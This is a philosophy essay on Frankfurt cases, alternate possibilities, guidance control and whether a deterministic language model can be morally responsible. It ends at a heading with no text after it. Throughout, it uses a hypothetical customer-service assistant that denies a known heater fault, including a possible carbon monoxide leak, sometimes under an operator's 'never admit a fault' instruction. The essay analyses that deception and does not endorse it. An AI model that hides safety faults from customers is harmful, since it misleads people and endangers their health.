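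Vihvelin's *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* uses a bet to argue that Black removes no alternatives when he doesn't intervene. Two people bet on a fair coin, and one of them always bets on heads. Her friend Black can predict each toss, and if he foresees tails, he tampers with the coin beforehand so that it has to land heads. This time he foresaw heads and did nothing, and the coin landed heads. The paper asks whether the loser was cheated.

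Vihvelin says no. Nobody touched the coin, and its chance of landing tails was one half. As long as Black is around, it never *will* land tails, but it does not follow that it never *can*. On some evenings it could land tails and happens not to, while on others Black has made tails impossible. If $P$ says that the coin lands heads, $\Diamond$ means "possibly" and $\Box$ means "necessarily", all we know about any particular toss is

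$$(P \land \Diamond\neg P) \lor (P \land \Box P)$$

and $\Box P$ does not follow from that. Vihvelin thinks anyone who infers it is reasoning like a fatalist, who argues that whatever will happen must happen. The same goes for Jones, who could have chosen otherwise on every occasion when Black left him alone.

The coin argument seems right about the bet, but it depends on what we hold fixed. Vihvelin stipulates that the relevant facts are the laws and the condition of the coin and its surroundings just before the toss. Someone who also holds fixed Black's plan and his perfect record of prediction will say that tails was impossible today too. Vihvelin can fairly reply that Black's plan had no effect on this toss, but that reply appeals to what actually influenced the outcome, which is what Frankfurt thought we should look at.

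Vihvelin also distinguishes interveners who act on an early sign from those who wait until the agent has started to do the wrong thing. A locked door is the second kind, since a prisoner can still try to leave, and so is the output filter.

Whittle accepts that Jones keeps a general ability to do otherwise, one he could exercise in a good range of circumstances, but doubts that this is the ability that matters. In her example, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. He still has the general ability to swim, but nobody would blame him, because he can't swim while tied to a chair. Jones likewise can't do otherwise with Black's device in place.

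She adds a case in which Black leaves his device in Jones's head permanently and programs it with every decision he wants Jones to make. By coincidence, Jones always makes those decisions unaided. Fara says elsewhere that a barrel nailed to a restaurant floor is no longer disposed to roll, because being nailed down has become its normal condition. By that standard, Jones has lost even the general ability to do otherwise, yet he still seems responsible for what he does. The assistant would be in the same position if its operator always ran it behind the filter. It would be strange if the model became less blameworthy because the filter had been in place for longer without intervening.

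Clarke's *Free Will and Abilities to Act* examines the more detailed theory in Vihvelin's 2013 book. Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on what a person is like, from wide abilities, which also require favorable surroundings. You have the narrow ability to play the guitar if you know how to play and are awake and uninjured. To have the wide ability, you also need a guitar and nobody ready to stop you if you reach for it.

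Clarke points out that incompatibilists worry that if determinism is true, it is never *up to* a person whether she uses an ability she has. They never thought determinism took away a guitarist's skill, broke her bones or hid her guitar, so showing that it leaves abilities intact does not answer them. Likewise, nobody doubts that the assistant can produce sentences about faulty heaters, but the customer wants to know whether it was up to the assistant to produce one in this conversation.

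The theory's appeal to trying raises further problems. Clarke imagines a medieval knight who is as clever and agile as his fellows but cannot look around for an iPhone, because he has no idea what one is and so cannot try. At least some abilities therefore seem to require being able to try. Clarke adds that if an agent can't try to do something that requires trying, it is hardly up to that agent whether it gets done. The theory also has difficulty with decisions. We don't normally decide to accept an invitation by first trying to decide, so an ability to decide is not a disposition to decide when one tries. This omission is serious because decisions are central to free will. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, also find that the new theories inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

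A greedily decoded assistant has plenty of information about heaters, so it differs from the knight in that respect. But with the weights, the prompt and the decoding rule fixed, it could not have begun an admission, and it is hard to find any earlier event that would count as trying to make one.

### List on free will in AI systems

The philosopher Christian List offers the most developed compatibilist account of alternatives for machines. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for free will:

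- **Intentional agency.** The system acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

List explains causal control with two conditionals. In his example, he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention is the difference-making cause if he would not have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised his arm with it in other similar circumstances. The precise state of his neurons is too specific to pass the first test, because a slightly different pattern of firing could have produced the same vote.

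List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as meeting them. He takes this test from Dennett, who counted anything as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But List does not want agency to depend on the observer, so he treats a successful explanation as evidence that the agency is real, not as what makes it real. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability.

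He has two arguments that such systems have alternatives. One is that if we have to treat a system as an agent with goals to explain its behaviour, we also have to treat it as having options. When we explain a vote by a person's preferences, we assume that she had several parties to choose from, compared them in some way and picked one. Explanations of machines often have the same structure. When we ask why a self-driving car failed to stop at a junction, we are asking why it drove on rather than stopping. The philosopher John Maier argued similarly in 2023 that we can apply decision theory to AI systems just as economists apply it to people.

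List's other argument explains how there can be options when every step of the computation is deterministic. We can describe an AI system in terms of vast numbers of operations in logic gates, or in terms of what it represents and aims at. The second description is coarser, so many different low-level states fit it. Suppose $f$ is the deterministic rule that takes each low-level state to the next, and $m(x)$ is the coarse description of state $x$. If we hold fixed the exact state $x$, only $f(x)$ can come next. If we hold fixed only the coarse description, the possible next steps are

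$$\{\, m(f(y)) : m(y) = m(x) \,\}$$

and this set can have more than one member. Imagine two versions of the heater assistant saved near the end of the same training run. They have the same information and, as far as anyone can describe them, the same goals. One gives "No" a score of 1.6 and "Yes" a score of 1.5, and the other has the two scores the other way round. With greedy decoding, each will always give the same answer to the same prompt. But the description that fits them both, in terms of goals and information, leaves the answer open.

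List calls an option that is open in this sense an agential possibility, and says free will requires possibilities of this kind. Determinism in the logic gates is irrelevant if our best account of the system describes an agent choosing between options. Predictability is irrelevant too. Friends who know that List dislikes alcohol can predict that he will order something else at a restaurant, but he still has a choice. By the same reasoning, a greedily decoded assistant may have had a choice about its denial even though it will give the same one tomorrow.

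List holds that we should attribute free will only where treating a system as a choosing agent is clearly the better explanation. This is his reply to the objection that his argument would also give free will to a chess computer, which considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best, and to a thermostat, which "chooses" to switch the heating on because it "believes" the room is too cold. We can describe the chess computer as a rule that takes each board position to the next, and the thermostat as a mechanical device, without losing anything. List admits that chess is less clear, because if we need the computer's scoring function to state the rule, we may still be using the language of choice. We can't do without that language for humans, and the same might be true of an AI system so complex that other explanations are impracticable.

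A language model is a borderline case for this test. An engineer can compute every score exactly, but the customer could not learn from the scores why the assistant denied the fault instead of admitting it. List doesn't claim that any current system has free will, though he mentions a 2025 paper in which Frank Martela argues that some agents built on language models do. Much depends on whether language models have beliefs and goals, the main point disputed by those who deny that they act.

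Even if the assistant passed all three tests, List would not conclude that it was to blame. He regards free will as a descriptive notion that helps to explain behaviour, and responsibility as a normative one. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but they are not responsible for what they do, because responsibility also requires moral agency, including the capacity to think in moral terms. So List gives the customer at most a reply to the excuse that the assistant had no alternative. The assistant might still be excused on the grounds that it did not understand why the denial was wrong.

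List gives no rule for how far two states can differ before they count as having different goals. In the example of the two saved versions, the answers are only a tenth of a point apart, but in the fault question "No" leads by a full point, so a state that produced "Yes" would have to differ by more. A second difficulty is that the more the assistant's goals explain its denial, the less room there is for a state with the same goals in which it tells the truth. An assistant with a settled aim of concealing faults might therefore have fewer agential possibilities than a careless one, although it seems more blameworthy. List could appeal to his argument from explanation, on which even the concealer faces two options and picks one for a reason. But then the options come from the way we explain choices, and the coarse description is no longer needed to establish them.

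The other difficulty resembles the objection to sampling. If the model's goals and information leave both answers open, some finer detail of the model determines which one the customer gets. In the two saved versions, that detail is a small difference in the weights that doesn't correspond to any difference in what the model wants or believes. This looks like luck, as a random draw does. List's third condition is meant to secure control, and it may do so once the model has formed an intention, but it doesn't explain why a model in that psychological state forms one intention instead of the other.

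### Kaiserman's kleptomaniac

List may also seem able to answer Frankfurt. Black is not part of Jones's psychology, so if we hold only that psychology fixed, Jones could have done otherwise. Kaiserman tests this answer with Ann, whose kleptomania causes her to steal Cecilia's bag. People who accept the principle of alternate possibilities usually cite cases like hers to support it, so they need a sense of "could" in which Jones could have done otherwise and Ann couldn't.

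List's sense of "could have done otherwise" seems too broad. He says that Ann had no alternative if her theft was the inevitable result of a compulsion, but Kaiserman replies that no act is ever the inevitable result of a compulsion alone. After Ann feels the urge but before she takes the bag, somebody could inject her with a serum that instantly cures her. This is compatible with everything in her mind when she felt the urge. She therefore could have done otherwise, and so could practically everyone else, which means the principle never excuses anybody. The same argument applies to the assistant, because its goals and information when the customer presses "send" are compatible with an engineer replacing its weights a moment later.

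An obvious repair is to hold the agent's surroundings fixed as well, including the absence of any serum, but this removes Jones's alternative because Black is part of his surroundings. Kaiserman sees no principled reason to hold fixed the absence of the serum but not the presence of Black.

List has a reasonable answer to this, because he does not use agential possibility against Frankfurt. As Kaiserman notes, he says instead that Black left Jones some smaller alternative. List can therefore treat Black and the serum alike, hold both fixed, and accept that Jones could not have avoided the act itself. With the output filter, the smaller alternative is easy to identify, since the assistant could have written an admission that the customer would never have seen. This answer keeps List consistent, but it makes his case depend on the smaller alternative.

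### Frankfurt's argument as a recipe

Kaiserman's broader objection is that no choice of facts to hold fixed will help. People usually treat the story of Black and Jones as a single counterexample, and look for a sense of "could" that avoids it. But Frankfurt invited anyone with a theory of "could have done otherwise" to fill in Black's methods according to that theory. Kaiserman reads this as a recipe for making counterexamples:

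1. Ask the defender for a case in which an agent could not have done otherwise, in whatever sense the defender prefers, and is therefore not responsible.
2. Keep whatever made the act unavoidable, but turn it into a back-up, and let the agent's own reasons produce the act before the back-up has any effect.
3. The agent still could not have done otherwise in that sense, but now seems fully responsible.

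If we apply the recipe to Ann, she steals the bag for her own reasons, but her dormant kleptomania would have made her steal it if she had decided not to. She seems as blameworthy as any other thief.

A Frankfurt case can also be built for the assistant. Suppose the operator adds a rule to the software that raises the score of "No" above every other whenever a customer asks about faults. A defender of the principle of alternate possibilities will say that the model is not to blame for a denial that this rule produced. Now suppose the rule changes the scores only if "No" is not already ahead, and it does nothing because "No" is ahead. If the model had no alternative when the rule was active, it presumably has none when the rule is idle, but an idle rule does not excuse the denial.

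A defender of the principle can choose a sense of "could" in which everyone always could have done otherwise, but then the principle is empty. Kaiserman sees only one other option, which is to let the actual causes of an act affect what the agent could have done. Joseph Keim Campbell did this in 1997. To decide whether someone could have done otherwise, he considers possible situations with the same laws of nature in which the person has no new abilities and no advantages except those that result from something they do there. This rules out the serum, because someone else gives it to Ann. The situations may also leave out any factor that was causally irrelevant to the act, such as Black or the dormant kleptomania. So Jones and the Ann who stole for her own reasons could have done otherwise, but the compulsive Ann couldn't.

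Kaiserman accepts that a definition along these lines might make the principle true and give it some content, but objects that it would do so only by relying on the facts about causes. He compares the principle with the claim that only people who can walk on Mars are bachelors. Given present technology, nobody can walk on Mars, so the claim is false. Given only human anatomy and Martian gravity, nearly everyone can, so the claim excludes almost nobody. Someone could rescue it by inventing a special sense of "can" that holds fixed the fact that a person has not walked on Mars for everyone except unmarried men. The claim would then be true, but we would learn nothing about bachelors from it, because whether someone "can" walk on Mars would depend only on whether they were an unmarried man. Kaiserman thinks Campbell's version of the principle depends in the same way on the causes of an act.

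The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody thinks Mars has anything to do with marriage, whereas people constantly connect blame with alternatives. Kaiserman answers that people don't connect blame with alternatives in Campbell's sense. If it sounds right to say that the compulsive Ann couldn't help stealing, it sounds equally right to say that the other Ann couldn't have avoided it, yet we blame only the other Ann.

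A defender might instead say that responsibility cannot rest on causes alone, because causation itself involves alternatives. For List, an intention causes an act only if the act would not have happened without it. If so, anyone who bases responsibility on causes is already relying on what would have happened otherwise. But this simple test fails when an unused back-up would have produced the same result. If the model had not favoured "No", the operator's rule would have put "No" ahead, and the reply would have begun the same way. The test therefore implies that the model's own leaning did not cause the denial, although it plainly did. A better theory of causation might avoid this problem, but the defender would still have to show that the theory relies on the agent's alternatives and not just on other kinds of conditionals.

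Vihvelin would reject the recipe's last step, because an idle back-up leaves Ann able to decide against stealing, just as a sleeping Black leaves the coin's chance of landing tails unchanged. This reply does not need Campbell's special sense of "could", and it works well for an agent who could have decided otherwise before anyone added the back-up. Whether the assistant is such an agent depends on the decoding. If the software samples, "Yes" had a 24 per cent chance, and the idle rule did not change it. Under greedy decoding, the defender first has to show that the assistant had an alternative without the rule, which brings back the problem of what to hold fixed.

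## The view that responsibility does not need alternatives

Frankfurt's followers judge an agent by how it came to do what it did. They would start with whatever led the heater assistant to answer "No", and they do not have to find a sense in which it could have answered "Yes".

### Why an idle fact does not excuse

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt holds Jones responsible because Black played no part in producing Jones's decision. He adds that Black's presence gives us no reason to think Jones would have decided differently if Black had been absent. Frankfurt thinks that when we judge someone, we should give no weight to a fact that helps explain neither what he did nor what he might have done in other circumstances.

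"I could not have done otherwise" excuses people like Kurt when it explains why they acted, so we might revise the principle to excuse anyone who acted *because* they could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt rejects this version too. Someone can do a thing both because he had to and because he really wanted to, and he may then be responsible for it. Frankfurt's own replacement therefore excuses people who acted *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

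Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, illustrates the difference with two drug addicts who are both content to be addicted. One takes the drug only because he believes he could not resist the craving. The other takes it because he wants it, and may not know that the craving is irresistible. On Frankfurt's theory only the second is responsible, because he could have the same reason for taking the drug as someone who isn't addicted.

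An output filter that never blocks anything can still help cause the denial. Suppose the operator's instructions describe the filter, and the model reasons that an admission would never reach the customer, so it may as well write the denial itself. The filter then partly explains why the model wrote the denial, so Frankfurt's argument no longer rules it out as an excuse.

Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, generalizes Frankfurt's thought into the Irrelevance Principle: if a fact is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an act, it is irrelevant to the person's moral responsibility. As it stands, the principle has counterexamples. Suppose Jones breaks a promise for personal gain, knowing that this is wrong. He would have broken it even without knowing this, so the knowledge does not explain what he did, but it seems to make him more blameworthy. Or suppose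 John sees a child drowning and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. The sharks do not explain why he walked on, but they seem to clear him of blame for failing to save the child.

Fischer replies that the promise case concerns how much blame someone deserves, and the shark case concerns what he deserves blame for. John is still to blame for something, such as not trying. Fischer therefore restricts the Irrelevance Principle to whether a person is responsible to any degree for anything in the situation.

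This deals with the counterexamples, but it also weakens the argument against the principle of alternate possibilities. Frankfurt held that Jones is responsible for the act he could not avoid. The restricted rule implies only that Jones is responsible for something, and Capes, who defends the principle, already accepts that Jones is to blame for deciding *on his own*. Fischer needs to show that this small alternative is not what makes Jones responsible. He argues that if Jones had started to decide differently, Black's device would have taken over, and what followed would not have come from Jones's own reasoning. Something different would have happened, but Jones would not have deliberately done anything different. Fischer calls such alternatives "mere flickers of freedom" and doubts that anyone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives has them in mind.

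### Whether other people agree with Frankfurt

Much of this depends on the verdict that Jones is responsible, and researchers have tested whether people in general share it. Miller and Feltz (2011), in *Frankfurt and the folk*, ran two studies. In one story, Mr Green wants a security guard, Mr Jones, to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight. Neuroscientists have secretly put a device in Jones's brain that will make him decide at midnight to steal it. Jones decides on his own to steal the car at exactly that time, so the device has no effect. Participants tended to hold him responsible, and it made no difference whether they thought he could have done otherwise.

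Cova (2014), in *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual*, gave the same story to 200 people and kept the 179 who agreed that Jones could neither have avoided stealing the car nor have done anything else. Of these, 163 (91 per cent) said he was morally responsible.

Cova also asked them why, and two people sorted the explanations of those 163. Both coders found that at least 80 per cent mentioned Jones's choice or decision, and about two-thirds or more mentioned that he acted on his own. Almost nobody gave Frankfurt's argument that Jones would have done the same without Mr Green. One coder found two people who did, and the other found one. When Cova asked directly, however, 82 of the 179 said they had compared the two situations. So people seem to share Frankfurt's verdict without relying on his explanation of it. Their stated reasons are weaker evidence than the verdict, though, because they had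 read three times in the story that Jones decides, or might not have decided, "on his own".

Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, tested a similar story in 20 countries. Martin is deciding whether to kill his friend Adam, who is having an affair with Martin's wife. Scientists are monitoring a chip in Martin's head and will change his mind if he decides not to kill Adam, but he decides to do it, so they never interfere. The team excluded the one participant in eight who misunderstood this. Among the remaining 2,525, 82 per cent said Martin acted freely, and the average rating of his blameworthiness was 5.90 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants in Asia gave lower ratings than those elsewhere for freedom, control, blame and punishment.

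Hannikainen and colleagues, unlike Cova, did not check whether participants thought Martin lacked an alternative. They checked only whether participants understood that the scientists did not have to interfere. Some may have thought he had an alternative, since participants rated his control over the killing at 5.00 out of 7 on average. A separate group read about a murderer in a deterministic universe. Only 47 per cent said he acted freely, and the average blame rating was 4.67. People who accept Frankfurt's verdict may therefore still think determinism matters.

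The surveys count against anyone who defends the principle as common sense, but they can't show that the common verdict is correct. Ota's *Frankfurt-Style Cases and Moral Responsibility* (2021) discusses philosophers who deny that intuitive judgments have ever served as evidence in philosophy and conclude that such surveys have no philosophical significance. Defenders of the principle can't easily use that reply if their own case rests on how obvious the principle seems. The surveys also concern human beings. Participants who say that Jones "made a choice" take for granted that he can make choices, and whether a language model can is in dispute.

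### Guidance control

If alternatives don't matter, something else has to explain why Jones is responsible when he decides for himself but not when Black's device causes his decision. The best-known proposal is guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza set out in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book. A person has guidance control of an act if it comes from the person's own process (they say "mechanism"), such as ordinary deliberation or habit, and that process is moderately responsive to reasons.

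The process that actually produced the act has to respond to reasons. To test this, we imagine the same process running when there is a good reason to act differently, and ask what it would produce. Jones's deliberation passes if a strong enough reason would have led him to a different decision. Black would have interrupted the deliberation before it got that far, but then a different process would have produced the act. So Jones's deliberation can be responsive to reasons even though Jones could not have done otherwise.

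Fischer and Ravizza divide responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. They require much more receptivity than reactivity. The process must be *regularly* receptive, meaning that it recognises reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to other people. An assistant that treated a small gas leak as a reason to warn customers, but not a large one, would fail this test. The process need only be *weakly* reactive, meaning that in at least one possible situation it recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and the person does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because weak-willed people are often to blame for what they do. Someone who sees that she should stop spreading a rumour, but carries on, is still responsible for spreading it.

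Vihvelin and Fara could describe the same feature of Jones as an ability to do otherwise, and their disagreement with Fischer and Ravizza is partly about words. But only Vihvelin and Fara have to show that this disposition gives Jones a real alternative while Black is watching.

Critics say that Fischer and Ravizza's standard is too low. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* accepts the general approach but argues that responsibility requires a much stronger kind of responsiveness. Others point out that a process can recognise reasons well in general and still be unable to recognise the one that mattered in a particular case. Suppose the assistant handles most product records properly, but its training left it unable to use anything under the heading "service bulletin", where the heater's fault appears. It might meet the standard, but blaming it for missing that entry would be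 harsh. Ovenden, in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), describes someone who acts intentionally through a suitably responsive process, and has accepted that process as their own, but intuitively does not guide the act. If the example works, the two conditions are not enough even for a human being.

*One more time* (Giraud, Neves Leal and Cova, 2023) gives indirect evidence on whether people care about responsiveness. The study asked 2,567 French speakers, recruited partly through a YouTube channel about philosophy, to imagine a day that repeats itself exactly. Every time, Bob and Charlie accept money to shoot their neighbours. Appeals to his humanity always change Bob's mind but never change Charlie's. Participants held both men responsible at almost the same rate, 91.7 per cent for Bob and 92.8 per cent for Charlie. This seems to suggest that people don't care whether a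 killer is open to reasons. But in the story, threats could stop Charlie, and a person who gives in to a threat is reacting to at least one reason, so Charlie may have guidance control too.

### Same model, different reasons

Greedy decoding gives only one answer to each prompt, but the model may still respond to reasons. To find out, we can keep the weights and the decoding rule the same, change the reasons in the prompt, and see whether the answer changes. Here are three prompts for the heater assistant, with scores invented for illustration:

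| Prompt | Score for "No" | Score for "Yes" | Reply begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records list an ignition fault, and the customer asks whether the heater has any known faults | 2.0 | 1.0 | "No" |
| The same, but the records add that the fault can leak carbon monoxide | 1.2 | 2.3 | "Yes" |
| The same as the first, but the customer types in capital letters | 1.9 | 1.1 | "No" |

The answer changes when there is a stronger reason to be honest, but not when only the typing changes. A model with weights $w$ gives the answer $a = g_w(p)$ to the prompt $p$. Determinism means that each $p$ has exactly one $a$, while responsiveness depends on how $a$ varies across prompts.

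One change of answer is weak evidence that the model responds to the danger. The words "carbon monoxide" probably came up alongside warnings in its training text, so it might give a warning whenever they appear. An engineer could test this by describing the leak without naming the gas, and by naming the gas in a sentence that says tests have ruled out a leak. A model that responds to the danger should answer "Yes" in the first case and keep its original answer in the second.

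In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) ran an experiment of roughly this kind on GPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus. Porter reports a temperature of zero throughout, although OpenAI did not let users change that setting for o1-preview. Each model had to decide whether a self-driving car should kill two pedestrians or its one passenger, and all four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter said that the passenger was the model's mother, all four sacrificed the pedestrians instead. They went back to sacrificing the passenger once there were enough pedestrians. The number needed was 3 for o1-preview, 5 for Opus, 8 for GPT-4 and 20 for Sonnet. When friends pleaded with the model, those numbers rose to 5, 30, 10 and 500 respectively.

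Porter takes the results as evidence that deterministic systems can respond to reasons. The models changed their decisions as the facts changed, and more deaths are a reason to change a decision. But friends' pleas are a poor reason for raising the number from 20 to 500, and the models' own responses on review described the social pressure as a bad influence. Changing a decision under pressure is therefore not always a response to reasons. The study is also small, as Porter acknowledges, and the models are now old.

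A model, like a person, can be receptive to a reason without reacting to it. An assistant that writes out its reasoning might note that the leak is a good reason to warn the customer, but then deny the fault. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports something similar in healthcare decisions. Much like people, language models judged patients less responsible for their illness if they had given up the drinking, smoking, drug use or bad diet behind it, but the models refused to act on those judgments. There are good reasons not to make treatment depend on blame, so this refusal isn't necessarily a failure to react to reasons.

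Deciding which process we are testing is harder. Suppose the operator's instructions include "never admit a fault". If we count that line as part of the process, we have to keep it in every prompt, and the assistant may answer "No" to all of them. If we count it as one of the reasons the model has to weigh, we can remove it and may find that the assistant is honest. Fischer and Ravizza have no general rule for telling processes apart and rely on intuitive judgments. A comparison with a human employee may help. We treat her boss's order as one reason among others because a serious enough danger would lead her to disobey it. So the engineer could leave the line in and make the danger worse. If nothing outweighs the instruction, it looks less like a reason and more like Ann's compulsion to steal.

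Fischer also argues that chance need not destroy control, which matters if the operator uses sampling. In his example, Black sees that Jones is about to vote for Obama and tosses a coin. On tails he would make Jones vote for Romney, but the coin lands heads and he doesn't intervene. Jones's deliberation led to a vote for Obama partly by luck, but it was the same as if there had been no coin, and Fischer thinks Jones has the same control over his vote. The example doesn't carry over easily to a language model, because Black's coin doesn't affect Jones's deliberation, whereas the random draw in sampling is the step that selects the model's token.

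### Sartorio and actual causes

Fischer and Ravizza deny that responsibility requires alternatives, but they still ask what a process would do in other situations. Carolina Sartorio holds that freedom depends only on the actual causes of the act. She can still require sensitivity to reasons, because she counts absences among the causes. Suppose Jones breaks a promise for money, but would have kept it if someone's life had depended on it. Then one cause of his breaking it is that nobody's life depended on it. Ann, who steals compulsively, would have stolen the bag whatever reasons there were against it, so the absence of such reasons was not among the causes of her theft.

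The three prompts are useful on this account too, as evidence of what caused the denial. The "Yes" in the second row suggests that the denial in the first had two kinds of cause: whatever favoured "No", and the absence of any serious danger in the records. For Sartorio, the denial has to have causes like these, and the answers to other prompts are only evidence of whether it did.

One of Sartorio's own examples may seem to cause trouble for this approach. A runaway train is heading for a switch, and a victim is tied to the track further on. An agent who wants the victim dead believes that part of the main track is missing and that the train will derail there, so he flips the switch to send it onto a side track. The train rejoins the main track after the gap and kills the victim. If the gap was real, the agent seems responsible for the death. If someone had already repaired the track without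 his knowledge, the victim would have died anyway, and Sartorio judges that the agent is responsible for acting with a bad intention but not for the death. The train never touched that stretch of track, so the track's condition there was not among the causes of the death. Fischer treats the example like the sharks case, as one about *what* someone is responsible for. Another possible reply is that flipping the switch did not cause the death if both routes led to the victim.

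The filtered assistant is in a similar position, since the customer would have been misled either way. By Sartorio's reasoning, the assistant might be responsible for writing the denial but not for the customer's false belief.

### What a model would still need

Anyone who drops the principle can no longer excuse the assistant by saying that it had no alternative. A deterministic model could then be responsible, but only if it met every other condition for responsibility.

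Ownership is one such condition. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which Ovenden explains as coming to see themselves as the agents of what the process does. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the condition as understanding and accepting one's way of making decisions. A model can easily write "I take responsibility for my answers", but it might write the opposite if the operator's instructions called for it. Better evidence would be that the model has an accurate picture of itself as the source of its answers, keeps that picture under different instructions, and acts on it, for instance by correcting a false denial.

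Guidance control can also be used to trace responsibility to the company. *Human-controllable AI* describes how Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted it in 2018 into a theory of how people can keep control of machines. They require that the system respond to *human* moral reasons and that we can trace its behaviour to people who bear responsibility for it. On their theory, if an assistant warned customers about carbon monoxide, that would be evidence that its designers had the right kind of control. The result in the second row of the table therefore does not settle whether the model or the people behind it are responsible.

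The process must also recognise moral reasons, and the three prompts don't show whether the assistant does. It might give the warning because the customer could die, or because the company could be sued. An engineer could test which by adding a line saying that nobody will ever review the conversation and that the company faces no penalty. If the assistant then went back to denying the fault, the earlier "Yes" was probably a response to the company's interests and not the customer's. If it still gave the warning, it would have passed a fairly demanding behavioural test. Sceptics would still object. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) lists their objections, including that an AI system lacks consciousness and moral understanding, and that it behaves *in accordance with* reasons without acting *for* them. Keshet, who shares their conclusion, still accepts that we can judge a model's outputs by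 moral standards.

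## The view that a model does not act at all

Frankfurt's Jones decides something for his own reasons and then does it. If the heater assistant has no reasons of its own and never decides anything, it can't take Jones's place in the example. Asking whether it could have answered "Yes" is then like asking whether a thermometer could have shown a different temperature. The thermometer could have, in some sense, but no one would blame or excuse it on that account. Philosophers have given several arguments that present models do not act, and only some of these arguments depend on determinism.

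### Keshet's argument

Keshet argues in five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose acts express commitments.
2. Having commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers, the design behind most language models, lack both of the capacities in step 2.
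5. So these models are not morally responsible.

The first premise rests on a contrast between someone who deliberately deceives another person and someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver has committed to a course of action, and we can ask them to justify it or take it back.

In the second premise, "intentionality" is the philosophical term for being *about* something, not for doing things on purpose. If I see what looks like a dog in a yard and think "There is a dog in the yard", my thought is about a dog, and I am mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is faulty but not mistaken, because the temperature means nothing to it. Keshet calls the thought's aboutness intrinsic and the reading's derived, since the reading is about temperature only because people interpret it that way. Commitment also requires ownership. A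 person who intends to keep a promise understands that the promise is theirs, can tell whether they have kept it, and can disown it.

If the assistant is like the thermometer, its denial is false, but the assistant has not lied or even made a mistake.

In the third premise, Keshet sides with the compatibilists. On this account, free will means acting for reasons and owning what one does, so it doesn't require indeterminism. Whether a model uses greedy decoding or sampling therefore makes no difference to whether it has free will. In both cases a rule picks a token that the model has not endorsed. Keshet extends this to models that reason before they answer, since such a model may write several explanations and keep the most frequent one without treating them as competing reasons.

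Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for matching statistical patterns in text, not for grasping what is true. He also draws on the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them, and on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 question of how symbols could acquire meaning if they were connected only to other symbols. Keshet cites studies in which models that also take in images or sound rely heavily on text and underuse the other inputs, so these models may not escape Harnad's problem either.

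This account of training leaves out reinforcement learning. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that rewarding a model for true answers gives its words the function of matching the world, not just other text. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, doubts this because the training data sets the standard, and that data may match the truth poorly.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another challenge, from the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod. He argues that a model produces words by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world, and that this is enough to give the words a meaning of their own. If so, the assistant's "No" is about the heater. But the overview points out that this leaves open whether the model produces the word intentionally, so it would still not give Keshet a commitment.

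His evidence that models lack commitments is weaker. He imagines a model that insists in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defends breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two. But people contradict themselves too, and an engineer can test whether a model can reconcile two of its own statements by showing it both and asking.

### The compatibilist and the functionalist

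A compatibilist might object that a deterministic process can be responsible if it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that language models qualify, because statistical correlations govern what they do and they don't recognise reasons *as* reasons. The first argument is weak, because a process that runs on statistical correlations could still respond to reasons. The second is better, though Keshet would have to explain what recognising a reason involves beyond answering appropriately to it.

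Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a computer could have beliefs if its parts were organised in the right way. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists usually also care about the organisation between the inputs and outputs. They would say that a state means something to a system when it plays the right role in that organisation, and Keshet offers no independent way to check whether they are wrong.

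### Whether the argument would rule out people

The argument that a model does not act because it only predicts tokens would also seem to show that people do not act, because their brains are only firing neurons. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for this kind of inference, which denies that a system has a capacity because its workings can be described in low-level terms. They compare it to concluding that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings.

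Keshet has a partial answer, since he allows that intrinsic intentionality may be a physical process and objects only to this particular mechanism. But he then needs a difference between brains and transformers that bears on agency. He suggests sensory contact with the world, and a point of view from which to endorse or disown one's actions. Sensory contact comes in degrees, and engineers can give a model more of it.

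List would ask whether treating the assistant as an agent best explains what it does. Keshet answers that being useful for predicting a system does not show that the system's beliefs are real. But List treats explanatory success only as evidence of agency, and we have much the same evidence about one another. Keshet could still say that this evidence is weaker for a language model, because training on human writing would make the model sound like an agent whether or not it was one.

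### Semler's test

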